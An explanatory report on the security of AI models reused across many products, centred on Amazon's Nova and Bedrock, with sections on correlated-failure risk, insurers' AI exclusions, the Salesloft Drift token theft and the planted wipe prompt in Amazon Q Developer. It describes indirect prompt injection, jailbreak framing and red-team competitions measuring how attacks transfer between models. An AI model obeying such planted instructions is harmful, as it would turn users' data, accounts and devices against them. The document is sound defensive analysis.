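# Security testing of AI models built into consumer and cloud products, and the risks of reusing one model in many places

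## How one AI model comes to sit inside many products

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once, on broad data, and that many different products then use. The same model may answer questions through a kitchen speaker, sort a retailer's customer mail and write code for a start-up, all at the same time. Security testers look for ways to turn these models against the people who rely on them, by making a model leak data, obey a stranger or help with something it should refuse. This work differs from testing an ordinary program because of downstream reuse, the use of one model, file, default setting or piece of code in many later products. A flaw in a shared part can reach every product that contains it, and can affect people who never chose that part and may not know it is there.

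Amazon's Nova models are a good example of reuse because Amazon trains them, sells access to them, builds them into its own household products and lets customers customize them.

### From training run to kitchen speaker

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Later rounds of training push the model towards giving useful answers and refusing dangerous requests. The weights then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. To use the finished model, a computer runs an input through these weights to compute an answer, a process engineers call inference.

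Most outside companies use Nova through Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A customer's program sends text to Bedrock, and AWS's machines run the model and return the answer over the network. The customer never holds the model's weights. Such a customer is called a downstream customer, meaning a company or person whose product or service runs on a model or platform that someone else supplies. There can also be more companies between the model and the person using it. For example, a software firm might build a booking assistant on Bedrock and sell it to dentists, which would put the patient who types into it three companies away from the people who trained the model.

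Amazon also uses Nova itself. When it launched a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) in late 2025, Amazon said that Nova powers Alexa and other Amazon products and serves AWS customers through Bedrock. Amazon (2026) confirms that Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, uses large language models from both the Nova family and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* reports that Alexa+ also uses Nova Act, which operates websites on a user's behalf. Amazon's description does not specify which supplier's models do which tasks, so a person who asks Alexa+ to book a table cannot tell from it whose model handled the request. A flaw in Claude could reach Alexa+ users, and a flaw in Nova might affect only some of their requests.

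Besides renting Nova, companies can use a service called Nova Forge to make their own variants by mixing their data into the model early in its training. Each variant starts from weights that Amazon has already partly trained, so it may well keep any weaknesses in them. Extra training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the training data has nothing to do with safety.

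Another route is distillation, in which a customer has a large model answer many thousands of prompts and then trains a smaller, cheaper model on the answers. AWS offers this on Bedrock, using larger Nova models to train smaller ones. The small model has its own weights, but it learned from the large model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

Finally, a developer can give the weights away. On December 1 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model outside the Nova line that customers may run on their own hardware and customise with their own data. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, or weights, and quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, inviting companies to "build it into your commercial products". After the release, Amazon has no list of where the model runs.

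### How far the models reach

Companies publish reach figures to impress investors, and each figure counts something slightly different. On October 28, Amazon (2026) wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences", which may include more than Alexa+. The last figure that clearly refers to Alexa+ is from early 2026, when Amazon reported tens of millions of customers and connections to tens of thousands of services and devices. Alexa+ then became free for Amazon Prime members in February, so the true number is probably a good deal higher now. Some of the gap between the two figures may also come from Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported from Amazon's results that more than 400 million customers used it in twelve months.

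Bedrock's customers are mostly organisations. AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), a recap of its August news, reported more than 225,000 active customers, including over 80% of the Fortune 100. CX Today's *AWS Delivers Its Fastest Growth in 15 Quarters, CEO Announces* had given a figure of 125,000 for the first quarter of the year. The number of people using Bedrock through these customers is higher, since each organisation may have thousands of users. However, the customer counts overstate the use of Nova, which is only one of the models on Bedrock. Amazon ranked Nova second among them by popularity on a 2025 earnings call transcribed by TipRanks, and the catalogue has grown a great deal since. Amazon's third-quarter results (2026) listed new Bedrock models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, and reported that the volume of text passing through the service had grown nearly 17-fold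 in a year. Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects most customers to use several models. If Jassy is right, Bedrock's customers have the platform in common more reliably than any one model.

Google's Gemini models reach more people than Nova by any count. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users by August 11, up from 950 million in July, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, also had over a billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Adding the two would count many people twice. Outside developers also send Gemini nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). In January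 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those for a new version of its assistant Siri, would build on Gemini. The app's user count leaves out anyone who reaches Gemini through Apple's models.

### What an attacker can do with a model

Prompt injection is text, sound or images that make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content the model reads for a user. Alexa+ could be exposed to this because a parent can email it a school schedule, and it adds the dates to the family calendar. If an attacker wrote the schedule, it could include an instruction to the assistant among the dates. The model receives the parent's request and the document as one stream of tokens, in which nothing reliably marks which words are instructions to follow, so it may carry out the attacker's instruction.

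A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for a poison recipe wrapped in a story about a chemist. The user is the attacker and wants the output, and anyone harmed is usually someone else. In indirect injection, the victim is the user, who may have typed nothing unusual.

How much either attack matters depends on what the model can do. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send mail, run code or control devices. Alexa+ acts as an agent when it orders takeaway food or books a ride. Cloud services carry a further risk because many customers share them. Each customer is called a tenant, and the provider should keep each tenant's data and programs isolated from the others'. If a hospital and a shoe shop both rent Bedrock, the shop should not be able to read the hospital's prompts.

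Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker can reach or damage after exploiting one flaw. A chat window with no tools has a small blast radius because the attacker only gets some bad text. Alexa for Shopping has a larger one. Jassy's case for it, as Constantin recounts, is that it already has a customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details, and can change delivery instructions and recurring orders. An attacker would want the same data and controls that make it convenient. The new Echo Dot speaker extends the blast radius to the home, since it connects Alexa to compatible lights, locks and thermostats.

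### Four parts that products share

"The model has a flaw" can mean several things, and the differences decide who is in danger and who can do anything about it.

| Shared part | Example of a flaw | Who is exposed | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model obeys commands hidden in a document | Users of every product that runs the model, and perhaps of variants and distilled models | The developer, by retraining; customers can only add protection around the model |
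| Serving code and hardware | An error lets one tenant read another's requests | Tenants on the affected system, whichever model they chose | The cloud provider, or whoever runs the servers |
| Default settings and permissions | A new agent starts with access to every file in an account | Customers who kept the default | The provider for new set-ups; often the customer for existing ones |
| Downloadable model files | The file runs hidden commands when a computer opens it | Everyone who loads that copy | The publisher can replace the file; each holder must then replace its own copy |

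Fixing a model's weights does not automatically fix the models and products already built from them. Amazon can retrain Nova and release the new version on Bedrock, but a company that adapted the old weights does not benefit until it repeats the adaptation on the new ones. A model distilled from the old version also needs its own retraining. Even an ordinary Bedrock customer may hesitate to switch, because the new version can change small behaviors that the customer's product relies on.

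The serving layer is easier to repair, because one team can fix it once for everybody. Its reach is also the easiest to underestimate, because it serves models from rival companies. Amazon reports that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, Amazon's own chip. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) that customers of OpenAI's models could have their requests routed automatically across several AWS regions. A customer who picks an OpenAI model on Bedrock to avoid depending on Amazon's models still depends on AWS's routing and machines.

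Downloading a model removes that dependence but creates others. Ergo's users can serve it with SGLang or vLLM, which Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the most popular tools for running open-weight models. A flaw in vLLM would therefore affect companies that run different models on their own computers, and each company would have to install the fix itself. Some model file formats can also carry program code alongside the weights, and that code may attack the machine that loads the file even if the model itself behaves well.

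Herrera notes that the industry sees open models as less secure than closed ones. That is fair for the weights, since anyone can study an open model or train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. It is less clearly true for the serving layer, because a company that runs its own servers faces no risk from other tenants. Default permissions are a problem for both open and closed models, and they are the main issue in the later cases of cloud agent platforms.

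### Why a repair to a model is rarely complete

An ordinary programming error is in a line of code that somebody can find. For example, a shop's website might check a visitor's password but not whether the invoice they ask for is theirs. Anyone who changes the invoice number in the address bar can then see a stranger's invoice. This works every time until the programmer fixes it by adding the missing check.

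A model that obeys a hidden command has no such line. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same attack can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Turning off the random choice does not help much, because slightly rewording the attack also shifts all the probabilities. The behaviour depends on billions of weights together, so the developer's main remedy is to retrain the model on examples of the attack paired with the right response. This makes the attack less likely to work for those examples and similar inputs, but it is hard to know how much it helps against wordings nobody has tried.

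Lowering the odds that each attempt succeeds helps, but an attacker can make up for it with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. If retraining cuts p to 0.1%, a hundred attempts give under 10%, but a thousand bring the chance back to 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances, but a provider may notice the thousand attempts and block the account.

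A large audience also raises the risk, because an attacker can make many attempts without trying the same person twice. An injection that worked once in 100,000 readings would probably go unnoticed in a test of a few hundred runs. If it reached 400 million shoppers once each, it would succeed about 4,000 times.

Developers could train a model to distrust nearly everything, but it would then refuse honest requests too. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* reports that university teams that attacked Amazon's coding models in a 2025 tournament found several such trade-offs between security and functionality. Agents also make many mistakes without being attacked. Jassy said in 2025, according to Outlook Business, that most agents doing multi-step tasks were accurate only 30% to 60% of the time. Amazon has since reported 90% reliability for Nova Act on browser tasks that early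 customers built. Even at that rate, one run in ten fails without an attack, so a successful attack can be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by putting an ordinary program between the model and whatever it controls. If a door lock's software requires a PIN, someone who fools the model still can't use it to open the door, provided the model doesn't know the PIN. In its third-quarter results, Amazon described a preview of a tool of this kind, Strands Box, which lets developers set rules for what an agent may do and access. Such rules apply every time, which retraining can't guarantee, but someone has to write them.

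### Whose job it is

*Security in Amazon Nova* describes how AWS and its customers divide security work under what AWS calls shared responsibility. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud", which means protecting the infrastructure that runs its services. Outside auditors regularly test how well it does this. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", and its duties depend on the service. AWS says the customer is also responsible for the sensitivity of its data, its own company's requirements and the laws that apply to it. For more specific guidance, AWS refers customers to the security guidance for Bedrock.

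If a dental practice with six employees uses a booking assistant that runs on Nova, AWS secures the data centre and the network. The practice, or the firm it hired, decides whether to include patients' records in the prompts and which staff accounts can see the logs. It also decides whether the assistant can cancel an appointment without a receptionist's confirmation, and whether the assistant reads incoming email, which could contain a stranger's instructions. The practice is also responsible for complying with health-privacy law. If the supplier moves the assistant to a newer model, somebody should check that the old protections still work, but a practice of that size is unlikely to know this check is needed.

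The split between "of" and "in" suits a rented database fairly well, because the database carries out the instructions it receives and the customer can correct a program that sends careless ones. It suits a model less well. When Nova follows a command hidden in a patient's email, AWS's infrastructure may have worked exactly as designed, which under this split makes the incident the customer's responsibility. Yet part of the cause lies in weights that the dentist cannot inspect or retrain. Amazon tests those weights before release, but it cannot test them inside this practice with these permissions.

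A bank can hire people to attack its own assistant and can press its supplier for answers. A dental practice can do little more than limit the damage a successful attack could cause. It can keep the assistant away from patient records and email and only let it offer open appointments, though this makes the assistant less useful.

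## Why one shared flaw differs from many separate ones

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a security failure that costs them $1 million. If each company runs its own software with its own flaws, about ten will have a failure in a typical year. If all 1,000 depend on one shared part with one flaw, no company has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year every company loses $1 million. The expected loss, or the average over many years, is $10 million a year in both cases (1,000 × 1% × $1 million).

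The two cases differ in how far a single year can stray from that average, as measured by the standard deviation. For n independent customers, each with a failure chance of p, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or about 3 customers here. For one flaw that all n customers share, it is n√(p(1 − p)), or about 100 customers. The table also includes an intermediate case of ten independent suppliers that serve 100 customers each.

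| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance that all 1,000 lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate flaws | $10 million | $3 million | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| Ten suppliers, 100 customers each | $10 million | $31 million | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One shared flaw | $10 million | $100 million | 1% | 1% |

Splitting the customers among ten suppliers makes bad years about ten times as common, but each one typically costs $100 million instead of $1 billion.

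Even a weak correlation between customers' failures makes the number of failures much more variable. Let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The standard deviation rises from 3 customers to 10 when ρ is 0.01, and to 32 when ρ is 0.1.

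An insurer that charges each company $12,000 a year collects $12 million. With separate flaws, claims would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a modest reserve is enough. With one shared flaw, the insurer would need 83 years of premiums to pay for the bad year, and that year could be the first. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many systems fail together because they share a cause. A company choosing a supplier has little incentive to pay extra to avoid one, because its own risk is 1% either way and most of the cost falls on others.

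### What raises the average as well

The example understates the risk of sharing because it keeps the yearly chance of failure at 1% however many companies share the flaw. Suppose an attacker needs $100,000 of skilled work to find a way in and can make $5,000 from each victim. Attacking one company that has its own software would lose money, but attacking a part that 1,000 companies share could bring in $5 million, so more people will try and keep trying for longer. If this raises the yearly chance of failure to 3%, the expected loss rises to $30 million. The difference between shared and separate software shrinks if finding flaws gets cheaper, because small targets then become worth attacking too.

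Harm can also grow faster than the number of victims. A dental practice that loses its booking system for a week can send urgent patients to another practice nearby. If every practice in the country loses the same system in the same week, no nearby practice can take them, and the firms that clean up after break-ins have a thousand clients waiting. If a joint failure costs each company $2 million instead of $1 million, the expected loss doubles again, to $60 million. The sizes of these two multipliers are only illustrative, but both effects increase the expected loss.

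### From Windows worms to hiring software

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this argument to computer security in *CyberInsecurity*, where they described Microsoft's dominance as a security risk in itself. The seven specialists wrote the report for a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, though the association says they reached their conclusions independently. They cited a figure of 94% for Windows' share of the software sold for US consumers' computers in 2002. Worms such as Slammer could spread from machine to machine because the next machine almost always had the same flaw.

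A spare server gives a hospital redundancy, which protects against random breakdowns because two machines rarely break on the same day. The spare doesn't help against an attack that works on both machines. For that, the hospital needs diversity, meaning a different kind of machine, just as a farmer plants a second crop in case blight kills the first.

The comparison with AI models is imperfect because a worm spreads by itself. Two companies' assistants on Bedrock normally have no contact with each other, so an attacker who knows how to fool the model must still get a document or message to each one. This slows an attack on the model's weights, but it hinders an attacker much less when the flaw is in the serving layer or in a place where one supplier keeps many customers' keys.

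Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, so that an attack built for one copy would often fail on another. Geer felt vindicated, but the change also showed that a single supplier can build some diversity into its own product. This is harder with a language model, because all customers on the same version normally run identical weights.

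*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of ordinary decisions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nobody attacks it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two hospitals each want to hire a surgeon, and one applicant is outstanding. Chance decides which hospital picks first. Both hospitals could buy an algorithm that spots the outstanding applicant 80% of the time and otherwise ranks them near the bottom. Each hospital's own panel spots the applicant only 60% of the time, but the two panels err independently.

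Each hospital does better with the algorithm, whatever the other one does. If both buy it, the outstanding applicant gets a job 80% of the time, because both copies make the same mistakes. If both had kept their panels, the figure would be 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), because the second panel can hire the applicant when the first wrongly rejects them.

The loss in this example is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice or pursue their own interests. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. A small average loss can still mean large losses for a few people if they suffer all the mistakes.

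*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often several systems all fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance. If two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If both wrongly reject the same 5%, the overlap is five times what chance predicts. The paper's "component-sharing hypothesis" is that systems with parts in common will have more overlap. On standard datasets for testing fairness, sharing training data reliably increased the overlap. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, depending on how the model was adapted to each task. Two products built on Nova may therefore fail the same people, but not necessarily.

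### How similar are different models' mistakes?

A company could try to avoid shared flaws by using a different developer's model from everyone else. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same answer when both were wrong. Leaving out the questions that either model got right keeps two accurate models from looking similar just because both are often correct.

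On HELM, pairs of models agreed on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face data they agreed on 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer had no public link that Kim and colleagues knew of, yet they agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so using one to check the other would have been almost useless.

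Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Exam writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, so two people who studied separately would also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. The study shows that models' errors overlap a great deal, but it does not separate the overlap caused by shared data or methods from the overlap caused by the questions.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models, including some from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them were probably weak candidates whom a careful human would also have rejected everywhere, so the 20% is not an error rate. But the result does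 show that applying to 20 firms that use a mix of models gives an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

The models in that study are now old, but later work on forecasting fits its findings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Part of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors because the same events surprise both of them.

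Copies of one model are even less useful as a check on each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies traded on 50 questions in a simulated market, and their errors had a correlation of 0.68. The effective number of independent forecasters is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), with the same bracket as in the variance formula above, or about 1.4 here. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

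*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that a task can have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety unless someone aims for it.

Wrong exam answers and forecasts are only indirect evidence about security, because two models can give the same wrong answer about history without both following the same hidden instruction. Other researchers have directly measured attack transfer, which is how often an attack developed on one model works on another.

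### Insurers and losses they can't spread

Insurance depends on most customers not claiming in the same year. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses have moved to the top of the industry's concerns.

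*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that one model failure could cause thousands of losses among policyholders who have nothing else in common. Insurers normally protect themselves by buying cover from larger reinsurers, which pool risks from many places. This works for storms because a hurricane in Florida doesn't flood Ohio, but a flaw in a popular model could affect both states on the same day. Insurers also can't see which models their customers use, so an insurer could believe it has 1,000 separate risks, as in the first row of the table, when it has the single shared risk in the last row.

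Insurers have reasons to exclude AI besides the risk of correlated losses. CSIS cites data showing that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and an insurer might want to exclude AI for that reason alone. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, adds that insurers have little history of losses to base prices on.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced standard wording for three optional AI exclusions. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined widely enough to cover most chatbots and coding assistants. CSIS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions, and that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs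 Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says that exclusions began taking effect as early as January.

Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not all do so. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quoted a lawyer and one of the people who wrote the standard forms, and neither knew how many insurers would use them. An insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to one that charges extra for covering it. There may also be less risk to exclude than the filings suggest. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, opposed broad exclusions in October and cited "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns its money by arranging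 cover, so Doyle has an interest here too. The short record of few claims can't settle the question, because we would expect the same record from a risk that causes no losses in most years and then affects everyone at once.

Some insurers are adding AI cover instead of excluding it. CSIS reports that CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and that underwriters at Beazley now ask customers how they govern their AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* says certain British insurers are making similar changes while American ones concentrate on exclusions. The specialist products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would help one company, but the insurer would still have trouble if all its customers claimed at once. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb,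 similar to the existing schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

### The stolen keys of Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat tool, owned by the software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It needs access to a business's other systems, such as its customer records in Salesforce. It gets this access through OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program act inside another without a password. Drift held these tokens for hundreds of companies.

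Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, dates it from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS, so each victim's loss could spread well beyond its sales records.

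No flaw in an AI model caused the theft. Salesloft traced it to the GitHub account rather than a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reported, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attackers had the chatbot's access credentials, so they didn't need to manipulate it. The shared part was the place where one supplier stored those credentials.

Estimates of the harm vary. One of Google's analysts told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to The Hacker News (2025). That number is probably too low, since companies don't always announce a breach. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, but extortionists have good reason to exaggerate.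 TechRadar's *Hackers claim to have stolen over a billion Salesforce records* (2025) lists three security firms, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Tenable, among the victims, and reports a ransom demand of nearly $1 billion. The consequences lasted into January 2026, when the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, which IT Brew (2026) connects to the original theft.

The case fits the argument about shared flaws fairly well. The attackers spent months on one supplier, which would be a lot of effort for one company's sales records. But the damage still depended partly on how much access each customer had granted. Google found that the attackers had also used tokens to read email, but only in a very small number of accounts whose owners had specifically connected them to Drift.

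### The destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025, Amazon released a version of the extension containing a stranger's instructions for an AI agent to wipe the user's computer. 404 Media first reported this in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

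AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an attacker got code into a release of the extension. The automated system that builds the extension had a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public code base, and the build system automatically included that code in the next release. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon's AI Assistant* dates the added code to July 13 and the release, version 1.84.0, to July 17. The extension had more than 950,000 total installations, but fewer people must have received the bad version.

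The model wasn't at fault here either, although the attacker intended an AI agent to do the deleting by obeying a planted prompt. Whether the model would have refused is unknown, because a syntax error stopped the attacker's code from running. McLaughlin reported in The Information that AWS said no customers lost data. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and 404 Media thought the commands probably wouldn't have worked anyway.

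No harm is known to have followed, but Amazon's safeguards did little to prevent it. A working version of the same code would have passed through the same build system and reached the same computers. A near miss like this is more useful for estimating how often such flaws reach customers than how much harm they cause.

### When a single supplier is safer

Despite these two cases, most companies would be less secure on their own than with a shared supplier. A dental practice can't run a build system more securely than Amazon. If 1,000 companies each spend $5,000 on security testing, each gets a few days of a specialist's time. If they pay the same $5 million to one supplier, the supplier can employ a team all year, and every customer benefits from each flaw the team finds.

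Even Geer and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They wrote that society can protect a unique and valuable target by concentrating people and training on it, and worried more about the millions of ordinary users who can't defend themselves. A cloud provider that runs a model on its own servers is much closer to the unique target than to those users. Geer later warned in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that farms with a single crop need ever more energy and fertiliser. The supplier's defenders could reply that it has the resources to keep increasing its spending on security.

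Sharing a model lowers the expected loss if the chance of a shared failure times its cost per customer is less than the chance of a separate failure times its cost per customer. In the example, attackers' extra interest tripled the chance and the joint failure doubled the cost, so the supplier's testing would have to cut the chance by more than a factor of six to make up for both. If testing cut it tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, the expected loss would be $6 million a year, compared with $10 million for separate flaws. A shared failure would still cost $2 billion in the year it happened, which would be about once every 330 years on average.

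Repair matters as much as testing. When 1,000 companies have separate systems, some will install a fix in a day and others never will. A supplier that runs the service itself can fix it for everyone at once, as Google could when researchers hijacked its Gemini assistant. On August 20, 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access tokens together, which 700 companies could not have coordinated by themselves. Suppliers don't always act quickly, though, and AWS was slow to change risky defaults on its agent platform.

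But the cancellation came 12 days after the thefts began, and it couldn't bring back the stolen data. Each company still had to search its own records for exposed passwords and replace them. Central repair therefore helps most when the supplier notices an attack early and the harm is reversible, or at least builds up slowly, and it helps less when secrets are stolen or files are deleted.

The supplier must also be able to reach the copies. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 of its extension and released a clean one, but the malicious code remained on every computer whose owner hadn't updated. AWS also had to warn people who had made their own copies of the extension. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described flaws in a component shared by Amazon Q's plugins for four programming tools. One flaw allowed a malicious project to run hidden commands if a user opened and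 trusted it. AWS could fix the component once for all four plugins, but the fix only protected users who received the new version.

The evidence on correlated errors also somewhat favours sharing a model. The top row of the table assumes that separate systems fail independently, but models from different companies don't seem to. If their security flaws overlap as much as their exam mistakes, a customer who switches from a well-tested supplier to an unusual one gets less protection than the table shows. The customer would also have less help securing the unusual model.

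A supplier can also make its own service a bit more like the middle row. It can keep different customers' tokens in separate stores, so that one break-in doesn't expose them all, and it can release a new version to a small group of customers first. Releasing to a small group first only helps if somebody notices the problem before everyone else gets the new version. AWS published its security notice about the Amazon Q extension six days after the release, so a one-day trial with a small group might well have missed the problem.

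## Experiments on whether an attack on one model works on others

A dental practice worried about flaws in Nova could move its booking assistant to a rival's model. How much this helps depends on how many of the attacks that work on Nova also work on the new model. Researchers call this transfer, and have measured it by taking attacks that worked on one model and trying them on others.

Two models can share a weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways. A weakness in a base model can also remain after a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data). A small model can also pick up a weakness from a larger one if it is trained on the larger model's outputs.

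### Attacks written by people

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. As Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Amazon. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a set of rules and a goal for the attacker. In one, the agent was a medical clerk and the attacker had to get another patient's records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

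The researchers then replayed successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that worked on a robust model usually worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks needed almost no adjustment. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the tested tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Zou and colleagues concluded that different AI systems were at risk of correlated failures.

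A follow-up competition concentrated on indirect injection and added a requirement that the agent's final answer to the user show no sign of the harmful action it had carried out. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for caution about its good result. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so favouritism by the attackers is unlikely.

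To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier, which Amazon also uses as a teacher for smaller models. They worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures are slightly inflated because each model's results include attacks developed on that model. The set held at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were developed on Nova. Even if all of those worked again, attacks from other models must have succeeded on Nova about 43% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so the 16% of attacks that worked on it were all developed on other models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

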